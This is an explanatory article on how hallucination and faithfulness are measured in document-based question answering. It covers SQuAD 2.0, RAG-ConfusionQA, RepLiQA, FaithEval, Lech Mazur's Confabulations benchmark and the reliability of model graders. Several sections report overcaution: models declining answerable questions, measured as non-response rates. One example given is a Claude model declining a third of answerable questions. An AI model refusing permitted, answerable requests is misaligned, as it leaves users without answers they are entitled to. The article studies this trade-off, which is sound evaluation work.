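# Benchmarks of hallucination and faithfulness in question answering from documents, and the reliability of their grading

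## What it means for an answer to be faithful to a document

In question answering from documents, a person gives a language model (a program trained on a very large body of writing to generate text) a document and asks it to answer a question using only that document. A lawyer might do this with a contract, or a company with its own manuals. Models sometimes misreport details, add material the document lacks, or answer questions it leaves open. Researchers call such content *hallucination* and measure how often each model produces it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test material with a scoring rule. The resulting percentages depend heavily on the benchmark's definition of hallucination and on how often the grader is wrong.

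### Faithful and true

A response is *faithful* when the document supports everything in it, and *factual* when everything in it is true in the world. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of model-written summaries that people checked by hand, illustrates the difference with a passage containing the claim that "water has a smell". A model that reads this passage and answers "water is odorless" has hallucinated, even though its answer is true. The answer "water has a smell" would be faithful to the passage but false.

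Preferring the document's answer makes sense for a contract with unusual terms, or a policy that changed after the model's training ended, because the model's general knowledge is less reliable there. It seems perverse for a false claim about water, and it can lead a model to repeat a document's errors. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly with no document, then supplied a passage in which they had edited one assertion to support a wrong answer. When they told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to trust the documents even if they seemed mistaken, it adopted the planted answer about 20% of the time, compared with about 8% when they let it fall back on its own knowledge. Someone who wants facts will see the 20% as the failure, but for faithfulness the worry is the other 80%, where GPT-5.6 did not simply give the passage's answer despite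 being told to trust it.

Research groups use different names for faithfulness. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure it in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, a Google benchmark, but call it factuality "with respect to given context".

### A bridge, and three questions about it

Here is a short invented document.

> The Halden Bridge crosses the River Mere at Eastwick. It opened in 1931 and has three steel arches. In 1974 the county closed it to lorries after inspectors found cracks in two girders. Cars and cyclists still use it.

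| Question | Faithful answer | Hallucinated answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the bridge open? (answerable) | "In 1931." | "In 1928." This is a hallucination but not a confabulation, because the document holds the answer. | "I can't answer that from the document." A non-response: the answer was there. |
| Who designed the bridge? (answer missing) | "The document doesn't give the designer." | "The engineer Thomas Reeve." A confabulation. | The same as the faithful answer. |
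| Why did the county demolish the bridge in 1974? (false assumption) | "The document mentions no demolition. In 1974 the county closed the bridge to lorries." | "Because inspectors found cracks in two girders." A confabulation. | "I can't answer that from the document." Also faithful, though less helpful. |

The designer and demolition questions are both *unanswerable*, meaning the document does not contain the answer. A *confabulation* is a substantive answer to such a question. The demolition question is also *misleading*, since its wording makes it look answerable. A confabulated answer to it is harder to catch than an invented engineer because the document does mention the cracks and the year. The demolition appears only in the question.

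Refusing to answer is correct for two of these questions but a failure on the first. Benchmark makers therefore have to count refusals on answerable questions separately to tell whether a model is careful or just refuses too readily.

### Contradicted, unsupported, and true anyway

"In 1928" contradicts the document, while "Thomas Reeve" is neither supported nor ruled out by it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) made a similar distinction for summaries. They called a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material in the source and *extrinsic* if it adds material from elsewhere. Later researchers mostly use these terms for contradicted and unsupported content, but *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for gaps in what a model knows from training, so "contradicted" and "unsupported" are safer terms.

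A benchmark has to count both claims that contradict the document and claims that the document doesn't support. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) unintentionally shows why. Its grading software, DeepEval, treats an answer as faithful if it contradicts nothing in the supplied text. Answers that the model wrote with documents scored between 0.893 and 0.902, while answers that it wrote without any scored 0.978, because there was nothing to contradict.

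Additions that are true but unsupported by the document are harder to judge. Suppose a model answers that the Halden Bridge opened "in 1931, during the Great Depression". The year does fall in the Depression, but the document doesn't mention it. Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate such additions, and they argued for tolerance. People who write summaries routinely draw on background knowledge, and doing so improves a sports report. Their own data made tolerance look risky, since over 90% of the hallucinations from their best system were wrong. But that system is far weaker than current models, so the figure is now weak evidence against tolerance.

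The better argument for strictness is that readers cannot tell a true addition from a false one without going outside the document. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT and two Google tools, Gemini and NotebookLM, on a journalist's task, with up to 300 documents about the legal fight over TikTok. They found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses (30%), though this rate is rough because one author did all the annotation. Few of the hallucinations involved invented names or numbers. Typically, a tool described an article as written for a general audience when nothing in the article indicated that, or restated a senator's opinion as fact. Such additions sound right, so a reader would rarely think to check them.

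Even annotators who agree to be strict need a rule for what counts as outside knowledge. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an article stating that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986. A summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. Anyone who follows golf will call that a paraphrase, but other readers have to look up what the green jacket signifies. Ding and colleagues address this problem with a definition. Let $D$ be the document, $E$ the facts of the outside world (excluding knowledge of the language itself), and $s$ a sentence of the summary.

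- $s$ is *supported* if $D$ implies it: $D \models s$.
- $s$ is *contradicting* if $D$ implies its negation: $D \models \neg s$.
- $s$ is *out-dependent* if $D$ alone does not imply it but $D$ and $E$ together do: $D \not\models s$ and $D \cup E \models s$.
- $s$ is *fabricated* if $D$ does not contradict it and even $D \cup E$ does not imply it.

The green jacket and the Great Depression are both out-dependent. Ding and colleagues labelled 2,044 summary sentences this way and found that about 9% were out-dependent. For OpenAI's GPT-5, 6% of sentences were contradicting or fabricated, and another 16% fell into the disputed classes (out-dependent, or ambiguous in wording). Counting the disputed sentences as hallucinations raises GPT-5's rate from 6% to 22%. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) says that differences in results between benchmarks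 partly reflect differences in their definitions.

FaithBench's annotators give a separate grade to additions that are true and acceptable. FACTS Grounding is stricter and forbids the model to use any outside knowledge. Under the strict definition, a hallucination is anything the document contradicts or does not support, so even a true statement about the Great Depression counts as one if the document does not support it.

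### Why finding the right document is not enough

Few users paste in the document themselves. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a search step called the retriever fetches passages from a collection and places them in the model's prompt, and the model answers from them. Some, but not all, bad answers are due to the search. In a 50-question pilot, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) found that models given all the right articles, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones, answered more accurately than models that had to rely on search, no matter how many results the search supplied, up to the top 100.

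But a perfect retriever would leave several failures in place. The model can misread or wrongly combine what it has. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, sorted test questions by whether the supplied text held enough information for an answer, and found that models gave wrong answers on a non-trivial share of those where it did. They concluded that question answering with documents "cannot be solved by improving retrieval alone". (They scored answers against a reference, so theirs is strictly a result about correctness, and in some cases the source and the reference disagreed.)

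A model can also find the right passage and then write its answer from memory. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), a test on scientific questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was good at identifying the relevant documents, but the details of its answers typically came from elsewhere. Citations offer little protection against this, because *Guaranteeing Faithful Evidence Extraction in Speculative Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a model that generates its quotations freely can imitate the format of a citation and invent the quoted words.

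Sometimes the collection does not contain the answer. A perfect search for the designer of the Halden Bridge returns the document about the bridge, but the model still has to notice that the document doesn't name the designer. Models seem to be worse at this when they are given documents. Joren and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%. Both models are from 2024. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, removed the search step and put the documents directly into the prompts of 35 newer and older open-weight models (models anyone can download and run). All of them invented answers to some questions about things the documents did not contain. The lowest rate was 1.19%, with the shortest prompts.

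### Three ways of grading

The most direct way to check faithfulness is for a person to compare the response with the document. Ding and colleagues had two trained annotators check every sentence, using web searches for the doubtful ones. This is slow, and people miss errors. RAGTruth is a widely used collection in which annotators marked hallucinated words by hand. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) reports that many hallucinated passages in it are unmarked, so software that correctly finds them loses points.

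A much cheaper method is to compare the response with a known answer. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025), in *FaithEval*, wrote passages with fabricated evidence that, for example, wood is magnetic, and marked a model correct if it chose the answer in the passage. Where they had removed the answer from a passage, they told the model to reply "unknown". Only that word counted as correct under their strict scoring, while a list of similar phrases also counted under a looser version. A fixed rule like this gives the same verdict every time, but it checks only part of the response. For example, a rule that searches for the correct date, 1931, will pass "It opened in 1931 and cost £40,000" even if the model invented the price.

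Another model therefore usually grades longer responses. A *judge model* is a general language model prompted to grade. A *detector* is a smaller model trained only to classify a text as supported or unsupported by a source. Both can grade thousands of responses in an afternoon, but they can be wrong, so someone has to check their grades against human labels.

### Measuring the grader

Suppose people have labelled 200 responses, 20 of them hallucinated, and a grader then goes through the same set.

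| | Grader flags it | Grader passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Faithful | 9 | 171 | 180 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of hallucinated responses that the grader flags, here 10 of 20, or 50%. *Specificity* is the share of faithful responses that it passes, here 171 of 180, or 95%. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 181 of 200, or 90.5%. A grader that passed every response without reading it would score almost as high on accuracy, at 90%, because 90% of the responses are faithful.

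*Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, corrects this misleading impression. The first grader scores 72.5%, and the one that never reads scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

*Macro-F1* does a similar job by another route. For each class, take precision (of the responses the grader put in this class, how many belong there) and recall (of the responses that belong there, how many it found), and combine them as

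$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

For the hallucinated class, precision is 10/19 and recall is 10/20, so $F_1$ is 51.3%. For the faithful class, $F_1$ is 94.7%. Macro-F1 is the mean of the two, 73.0%, compared with 47.4% for a grader that labels every response faithful. Unlike balanced accuracy, macro-F1 changes with the share of responses that are hallucinated. If only 20 responses in 1,000 were hallucinated, the same grader would score about 61%, so macro-F1 figures from different test sets are not directly comparable.

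Accuracy can make a worse grading prompt look better. When Jacovi and colleagues tested grading prompts for FACTS Grounding, OpenAI's GPT-4o had an accuracy of 83.74% with one prompt but passed 98.39% of the responses it should have flagged, which gives a balanced accuracy of 50%. With another prompt, the same model had a lower accuracy, 80.54%, but a balanced accuracy of about 75%. They chose prompts by macro-F1, which correctly ranked the second prompt higher.

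Ding and colleagues report how well graders detected hallucinated sentences in summaries, excluding disputed sentences. GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5% and caught 71% of the hallucinated sentences, but it had some advantage because it had helped flag doubtful human labels for review. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, caught only 21.3%, though nearly all the sentences it flagged were hallucinated. Two specialised detectors, Lynx 70B and MiniCheck 7B, reached balanced accuracies of 66.1% and 60.8%.

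Errors of this size do more than add noise. If a model's true hallucination rate is $h$, the rate that a grader reports is, on average,

$$\text{sensitivity} \cdot h + (1 - \text{specificity}) \cdot (1 - h).$$

With the grader in the table, a model that hallucinates in 10% of its responses gets a reported rate of 9.5%, which is close to the true rate only because the missed hallucinations and the false alarms nearly cancel. A model with a true rate of 2% gets a reported rate of 5.9%, and most of that is false alarms. The second model hallucinates a fifth as often as the first, but its reported rate is about three-fifths as high.

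## Questions the document cannot answer: SQuAD 2.0 and its successors

Grading a long response means checking every claim in it. Replies to a question that the document doesn't answer are easier to grade, because the only good reply is a refusal or a remark that something is wrong with the question. Such questions are hard to write, because the answer has to be missing from the document but nothing else about the question should give that away.

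### SQuAD 2.0

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading test for computers. Each item pairs a question with a paragraph from Wikipedia, and the system has to pick out the words that answer the question. In the first version every question had an answer, so a system could do well by choosing whichever phrase seemed most related to the question, without checking that the phrase answered it.

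In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) removed the guarantee that the paragraph answers the question. They paid crowdworkers to write up to five questions per paragraph that the paragraph could not answer, and showed them existing SQuAD questions as examples. Each new question had to refer to something in the paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer. For instance, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling without naming it, and then mentions the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A crowdworker asked, "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", to which a careless reader will reply "Bald Eagle Protection Act".

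SQuAD 2.0 combined 53,775 of these questions with the old ones. On an unanswerable question, a refusal scores 1 and any other response scores 0. On an answerable question, the main score is again called F1, but here it measures how much the answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer. Of the 8,862 questions in the test set, 4,332 are unanswerable, so a system that refused every question would score 48.9.

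The best system that Rajpurkar and colleagues tried scored 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, while the same design had scored 85.8 on the first SQuAD. People scored 89.5, only slightly below their 91.2 on the first SQuAD. When systems answered an unanswerable question, about half of their answers exactly matched the plausible ones that the crowdworkers had planted, and the same was true of people.

Systems overtook the human score on SQuAD's public leaderboard in 2019. This is weaker evidence of careful reading than it seems, because SQuAD 2.0's training set includes 43,498 unanswerable questions by the same kind of writer as the test questions, so a system could learn the writers' habits as well as how to read.

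### What makes a question misleading

Rajpurkar and colleagues sorted 100 of their unanswerable questions by what makes each one unanswerable. The table illustrates their categories with questions about the Halden Bridge, which opened in 1931 and was closed to lorries but not cars in 1974 after inspectors found cracks in two girders.

| What the writer did | Share | Example | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
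| Swapped a name, number or date | 21% | What did inspectors find in 1931? | Cracks in two girders |
| Used an opposite | 20% | When did the county reopen the bridge to lorries? | 1974 |
| Used a phrase that the text rules out | 15% | Why did the county close the bridge to all traffic? | Cracks in two girders |
| Added or removed a negation | 9% | What did the inspectors not find? | Cracks in two girders |
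| Set a condition that nothing meets | 4% | In what year did the last car cross the bridge? | 1974 |
| Asked for something the text leaves open | 24% | Who built the bridge? | The county |

(The remaining 7% turned out to be answerable.) In the first four rows, the document has nearly everything the question mentions, and the reader has to notice one mismatch. Most of these questions also make an assumption, for example that the county reopened the bridge.

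Unanswerable questions are much harder for systems to recognize when the paragraph contains a tempting answer. Rajpurkar and colleagues also made unanswerable questions automatically, either by pairing a question with a different paragraph from the same article or by swapping words according to fixed rules. Systems trained and tested on these two sets scored up to 83.0 and 89.6 respectively, compared with 67.6 on the crowdworkers' questions. A mismatched paragraph is often about something else, which a system can detect without close reading.

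The wording of handwritten questions can also reveal which ones are unanswerable. If writers often use "never" or "unconditionally" in unanswerable questions, a system can learn to refuse when it sees those words. Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues (2025), in *CLAPNQ*, avoided part of this problem by taking real search queries and choosing the unanswerable ones so that their first words ("what", "where", "who") had the same distribution as those of the answerable ones. But they paired each unanswerable query with a random passage from a Wikipedia article, which is close to the method that Rajpurkar and colleagues had found too easy.

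Real users also don't set out to mislead anyone. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) objects that SQuAD 2.0 treats all unanswerable questions alike, when a good system might respond differently to different kinds. In that study, a sample of 100 unanswerable search queries included 20 that weren't questions, such as a search for a Mariah Carey tour. Among sensible questions about privacy policies, over 95% of the unanswerable ones asked for something a reader could reasonably expect a policy to cover. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) lists false premises, failed searches and questions too vague to interpret among the reasons a question can't be answered. A high score on misleading questions therefore shows that a model resists being misled, but it may be a poor guide to how the model handles an ordinary gap in a document.

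### Questions written by a model

Crowdworkers are expensive, and a company that wants to test a model on its own documents can't easily hire them for each new collection. Peng, Nian and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-ConfusionQA*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write the questions instead. They started from 2,000 news articles published in 2024, cut to roughly 300 words each, and used a procedure they call guided hallucination:

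1. GPT-4o-mini lists the factual claims in an article.
2. A program blanks out a third of the claims, and GPT-4o-mini guesses what they were without seeing the article. The guesses replace the originals, and the program moves on to the next third. It repeats this for several rounds.
3. GPT-4o-mini deletes every guess that the article or the original claims support.
4. It writes one question about each guess that is left.
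5. It discards any question that the article answers.

The guesses fit the neighbouring claims because the model bases them on those claims. For example, one article about American football reports that Justin Jefferson has recovered from an injury to his quad, a thigh muscle. The generated question asks how his hamstring trouble will affect his team's chances in the next match. If a model responds by discussing the team's chances, its answer relies on an injury that the article never mentions.

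This false premise is one of three kinds of confusion in the set. Other questions ask for information the article leaves out, and some are ambiguous, such as one about "his performance" when the article covers several players. An ambiguous question may be answerable once someone clarifies it, so the scores don't exactly measure the share of unanswerable questions that a model handles well.

Given a plain instruction to answer from the document, both the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 handled about 73% of the 10,218 confusing questions correctly, compared with 15% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A response that attempted an answer before pointing out the problem counted as a failure. GPT-4o-mini also graded the responses, and its grades agreed with human labels on 98.2% of a small sample.

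The main risk in this method is that an error in step 5 leaves an answerable question in the set. Peng and colleagues had students label 216 questions, and found that the intended label was right for 94.91% of them. Six of the eleven errors were questions wrongly labelled confusing. That error rate is similar to the 7% in SQuAD 2.0, and it limits what either set can measure. If 7% of the supposedly unanswerable questions have answers, a model that reads perfectly will appear to confabulate on about 7% of them. Two models with true confabulation rates of 1% and 3% would be hard to tell apart. One remedy is to have a person check every question, as was done for the 201 questions in the Confabulations benchmark.

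A second risk is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, filtered them and graded the responses. When Peng and colleagues compared how well models recognise confusing questions, GPT-4o-mini came first. But the questions had already passed its filter, so the comparison favours it.

Both kinds of question average 16 words, so length doesn't reveal which kind a question is. But one prompt asked for clear questions and the other for "intentionally confusing" ones, and a model might detect the difference in style.

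### Documents invented for the test

All these tests have a further weakness if the model already knows the subject. A model that gives the right answer may have read the document, or may have remembered the fact from training. Peng and colleagues chose recent news partly for this reason. Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024), in *RepLiQA*, went further and commissioned 17,954 documents about imaginary people, places and events, each about 1,000 words long. (RIKER, a later benchmark, also has questions about invented entities.)

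One document in RepLiQA is an article on cybersecurity in education that describes a ransomware attack on the fictional Greenfield University. The question is which incident on October 15, 2023 showed the role of insiders in such breaches. The answer is the attack on the university, which no model could have learned from the internet.

The unanswerable questions, about a fifth of the 89,770, were produced differently from those in SQuAD 2.0. One group of workers wrote questions after seeing only an automatic summary of the document. A second group tried to answer them from the full text and marked those they couldn't. Because the writers did not know which questions would be unanswerable, they could not give those questions telltale wording. But nobody made sure the document contained a plausible wrong answer, so some of these questions may be easy to refuse. The earlier NewsQA dataset used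 summaries in the same way, and Rajpurkar and colleagues found that some of its supposedly unanswerable questions had answers.

To see how much models rely on memory, Monteiro and colleagues compared RepLiQA with TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions with documents from Wikipedia. They ran some models with and without the documents. The figures are recall, the percentage of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer.

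| Model | TriviaQA, no document | TriviaQA, with document | RepLiQA, no document | RepLiQA, with document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 86.8 | 8.6 | 60.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 86.4 | 87.0 | 16.8 | 56.4 |
| Mistral Large | 88.1 | 86.8 | 26.5 | 72.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 34.7 | 59.0 |

Giving models the documents made almost no difference to their scores on TriviaQA, and GPT-4o did better without them. A good TriviaQA score is therefore poor evidence that a model can use a document to answer questions. On RepLiQA, every model needed the document to do well.

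Monteiro and colleagues also take the lower scores on RepLiQA, even when models are given the documents, as a sign that models rely on memory. This inference seems less secure, because some of the gap may come from the scoring. RepLiQA's reference answers are often full sentences, which a short correct answer will match only in part.

Inventing the documents did not completely prevent models from answering from memory. GPT-3.5's score of 34.7% without documents is partly due to its long answers, which contain more of the reference words by chance. But some questions could be answered without the document. One asks what the Banshee is an omen of in folklore, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered death. Another asks what a fictional Dr. Moreno said about lack of sleep, and the model correctly guessed that it raises the risk of depression and anxiety, which was already known outside the document.

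There are also signs that a language model wrote some of the documents, although the contractor denied it. Monteiro and colleagues found 25 documents ending with a bracketed note that the writer had left out the conclusion at the user's request. Text written by one model may be easier for another to guess.

The models tested refused to answer the unanswerable questions more often with the document than without it. Joren and colleagues, using a different set of questions, found that documents made models less likely to refuse. The effect of a document on refusals probably depends on the questions and the prompt.

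Once documents are online, developers can train on them. Monteiro and colleagues therefore split RepLiQA into five parts and scheduled their release between June 2024 and June 2025. They proposed measuring the *leakage gap*:

$$\text{score on the first part} - \text{score on the latest part}.$$

A model that has trained on the first part but not the latest should do better on the first. The method works only while at least one part is missing from the model's training data. If the last part came out on schedule, a model trained in 2026 could have trained on all five, and its leakage gap would be near zero even if it had memorised them all.

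### Altering the document instead

FaithEval, which Ming and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. Most of its material comes from ten well-known question sets, including SQuAD and TriviaQA, which models may well have seen in training. FaithEval keeps the original questions and uses GPT-4o to change the documents. Since people wrote the questions with an answer in mind, the wording can't reveal that the answer is now missing. GPT-4o makes three kinds of changes.

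For the 2,400 *unanswerable* items, GPT-4o altered the passages to remove the evidence for the answer. One altered passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took public transport in 2015, but the question asks which group was larger in 2009, so the model should reply "unknown". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, replying "unknown" on 62% of these items, ahead of GPT-4o at 60%. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of questions correctly with the original passages but replied "unknown" to only 7.4% with the altered ones.

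Each of the 1,500 *inconsistent* items pairs the original passage with an altered copy. In one, the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in the first document and William Shakespeare in the second, and the right reply is "conflict". When told to look out for conflicts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored over 93%. But when Ming and colleagues added the same instruction to ordinary passages with no conflict, Claude's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%.

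The roughly 1,000 *counterfactual* items, such as the one about magnetic wood, are school science questions with an invented passage supporting a wrong option. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly with no passage, but when given the passage, it chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. *HalluLens* (2025), a survey and benchmark of hallucination, points out that this task conflicts with developers' usual aim, since they mostly train models to be accurate about the world and the task rewards models for choosing a false answer when the passage supports it.

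Adding the three scores into a single faithfulness score would be a mistake, because following a document and noticing what it lacks are different abilities. Phi-3-mini, one of the smallest models, came first on the counterfactual items and near the bottom on the other two kinds. A model that always copies an answer from the passage would show this pattern, since it would do well when the passage contains a false answer and badly when it contains no answer or two answers.

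Some questions may still be answerable here too, because GPT-4o might fail to remove every trace of the evidence. Ming and colleagues had a second model check the passages and then had three people judge the unanswerable ones, with agreement above 98%. Their looser scoring rule accepts any response containing the word "not" as a refusal, so it would wrongly accept "Transit was not larger". That rule raised Phi-3-medium's score from 7.4% to 25.3% but hardly changed the scores of the strongest models.

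Recall is harder to deal with. A model that names the right answer after GPT-4o has removed it from the passage has probably remembered it, but one that gives a wrong answer may have misread the passage. FaithEval scores both as failures to say "unknown". *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) separates them by asking the same question twice, once with a context $c^+$ that contains the key information and once with a context $c^-$ that lacks it. A faithful model answers with $c^+$ and refuses with $c^-$. Only a *correct* answer with $c^-$ is a possible sign of recall. The sign is imperfect, since a model that guesses between carpooling and transit will be right half the time.

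### Newer models

All the scores above come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and results for 2025 and 2026 models on these four sets are hard to find. FaithEval is still in use. *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, includes all three kinds of FaithEval item. *Thomson* (2026), which concerns the further training of frontier models, keeps the unanswerable and inconsistent items because lawyers often face incomplete case files and sources that disagree.

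The closest evidence on current models is Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-5.6 usually did not adopt the planted wrong answers. But that experiment used only questions the model could already answer, so it did not test whether GPT-5.6 would notice that the 2009 figures for Dallas are missing.

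## The Confabulations benchmark: misleading questions checked by a person

In the earlier tests, a few per cent of the supposedly unanswerable questions turned out to have answers. Lech Mazur, who founded city-data.com, tried to avoid such errors in his Confabulations benchmark by having a person check every unanswerable question. The benchmark gives a model a document and a misleading question about it, and records whether the model answers anyway. Mazur says nobody funds his benchmarks and he makes them mostly out of curiosity, not to publish papers, so this one has not been peer reviewed. He publishes it on GitHub.

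### How Mazur chose the questions

Mazur used recent articles so that their contents would not be in the models' training data. He used language models to generate questions about the articles, then narrowed the list in three ways.

- A separate judging step removed compound questions, which the models kept writing despite clear instructions. "When did the Halden Bridge open, and who designed it?" would be one. The document answers half of it, so no single verdict fits the reply "In 1931".
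- Mazur kept only questions on which at least one model had confabulated. This reduced the number that a person had to read.
- A person checked the questions against the articles and kept only those that the articles clearly did not answer. Only some of the models' suggestions passed.

By February 2025 there were 201 questions.

Confirming that a document lacks an answer takes more work than confirming that it contains one. A single sentence can show the year a bridge opened, but someone has to read the whole document to confirm that it never names the designer. That person also has to decide what counts as an answer. The Halden Bridge passage doesn't give the bridge's age when the county closed it to lorries, but a reader can subtract 1931 from 1974. Whether lorries can cross it today is a matter of judgement, because the passage says that cars and cyclists still use the bridge, which only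 suggests that lorries don't.

Mazur mentions no second reader and doesn't estimate how often the first one was wrong. The only clue is that the set grew from 192 questions in October 2024 to 201 in February 2025 although he had added 17, so he must have dropped about eight of the originals. He doesn't explain why in his change log. If those eight turned out to have answers, the original check had an error rate of about 4%, which is not much better than in the earlier tests.

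A model could get a perfect score on these questions by declining to answer all of them. Mazur therefore also asks 2,612 hard questions whose answers are in the same documents, and records the non-response rate, which is how often the model declines to answer. He describes a human check only for the 201 unanswerable questions. If some of the 2,612 don't have a clear answer, a careful model will lose points for declining them.

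### Why most replies are easy to grade

In Mazur's benchmark, a person checks the questions against the documents instead of checking the replies. Once that person has established that the document doesn't name the bridge's designer, any name a model gives is a confabulation, and the grader doesn't need to open the document. Each of the 201 questions needs this check only once. Mazur's ranking of August 2025 has 66 entries, so the same 201 checks are used to grade more than 13,000 replies.

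This works well when the reply is either an engineer's name or a statement that the document doesn't give one. Other replies are harder to sort. The table shows made-up examples of replies to the misleading question from the first section, "Why did the county demolish the bridge in 1974?"

| Reply | Does it answer the question? |
|---|---|
| "Probably because of the cracks, though the document doesn't say so directly." | Yes. The hedge covers the reason but not the demolition, which the model accepts as fact. |
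| "The document gives no reason. Bridges of that age usually came down because of corrosion." | Unclear. The model declines and then offers an answer, which a user may well take away. |
| "It didn't. It closed the bridge to lorries because inspectors found cracks in two girders." | No. This is the best possible reply, but it shares most of its words with the confabulated answer. |
| "The document doesn't say why the county demolished the bridge." | No, but the reply repeats the false assumption. |
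| "It didn't. The county demolished the bridge in 1982." | No. The model corrects the question and then invents a new fact. |

A grader that reads the whole reply can judge the hedged guess and the correction fairly easily, but one that looks for key phrases would get the correction wrong. The refusal followed by an answer needs a rule, and benchmark makers can reasonably choose different ones. Peng and colleagues, for instance, failed any reply that attempted an answer before pointing out the problem, but that rule doesn't cover a reply that points out the problem first and then answers.

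The last two replies show a limit of the method. Neither answers the question, so neither is a confabulation, but both tell the user that the county demolished the bridge. To catch them, the grader would have to compare each reply with the document, which the method was designed to avoid. A low confabulation rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the replies are faithful.

The benchmark's main page doesn't state whether a person or a judge model sorts the replies, or what rule applies to mixed ones. If ten of a model's 201 replies are mixed, the choice of rule can change its confabulation rate by 5 percentage points, the gap between the top two models in the August 2025 ranking.

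Neither rate counts wrong answers to answerable questions, so a model could do well on this benchmark and still misread documents often. For example, if a model gives 1928 as the year the Halden Bridge opened, it has hallucinated. But its non-response rate doesn't rise, because it gave an answer, and its confabulation rate doesn't rise, because the question isn't one of the 201 misleading questions. Mazur says he left accuracy out to keep the benchmark about confabulation alone, and he suggests looking at accuracy benchmarks as well.

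### Mazur's criticism of model-graded summaries

Mazur designed his benchmark partly in reaction to a popular hallucination leaderboard on GitHub, which he says uses a model to evaluate summaries. He reports that this method produced a very high error rate and different rankings, and elsewhere he calls the leaderboard's grading "highly inaccurate". He doesn't name the leaderboard, but the description fits Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, which uses a detector to decide whether a model's summary of a document contains hallucinations.

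He does not support the claim with the number of summaries checked, an error rate, or examples of wrong verdicts. The difference in rankings is weak evidence by itself, because a model can be good at summarising an article and bad at resisting a misleading question, or the reverse. The two rankings could therefore differ even if every verdict in both were right. To show that the grading was at fault, someone would have to label a sample of the summaries by hand and count the detector's mistakes.

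Bao and colleagues did something close to this with FaithBench. The best detector they tested reached a balanced accuracy of only 58%, not far above guessing. This supports Mazur's suspicion, but FaithBench includes only challenging cases, so the result doesn't show how often a detector is wrong on ordinary summaries. Mazur made his claim in 2024 and repeated it unchanged in August 2025 without reporting a new check, though graders may have improved in the meantime.

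### The ranking of August 2025

Mazur ranks models by the simple average of their confabulation and non-response rates, where lower is better. The table shows some of the 66 entries in the 7 August 2025 version. "Reasoning" means the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Rank | Model | Confabulation rate | Non-response rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5 (reasoning, medium setting) | 10.9% | 9.8% | 10.34 |
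| 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (May preview) | 5.9% | 15.3% | 10.62 |
| 8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.0% | 20.8% | 12.38 |
| 13 | Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 2.5% | 23.9% | 13.20 |
| 20 | o3 (reasoning, high setting) | 24.8% | 4.0% | 14.38 |
| 37 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14.4% | 20.9% | 17.62 |
| 41 | Claude Opus 4.1 (no reasoning) | 4.0% | 33.1% | 18.51 |
| 54 | Llama 3.3 70B | 17.8% | 27.8% | 22.81 |
| 66 | Gemma 3 27B | 66.3% | 14.2% | 40.26 |

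Models with very low confabulation rates declined many questions they could have answered. Claude Opus 4.1 confabulated on about 8 of the 201 questions but declined a third of the answerable ones, while OpenAI's o3 did nearly the reverse. The ranking weights the two rates equally, and GPT-5 would drop from first to eighth if confabulations counted double. But declining more doesn't explain every difference between models, since Google's Gemma 3 27B did worse than GPT-5 on both measures.

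Mazur noticed early on that Meta's Llama models respond cautiously, so they confabulate less but decline more. In October 2024, Llama 3.1 70B confabulated on 13.5% of the unanswerable questions and declined 31.4% of the answerable ones. Qwen 2.5 72B, a model of about the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, had rates of 29.7% and 5.8%. Much of the difference in confabulation rates could come from Llama declining more often rather than reading documents better. Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, broke the pattern. It confabulated on 28.2% and declined 16.9%, both worse than the 22.3% and 8.4% of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024.

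Later versions of GPT-4o moved the other way, towards answering more.

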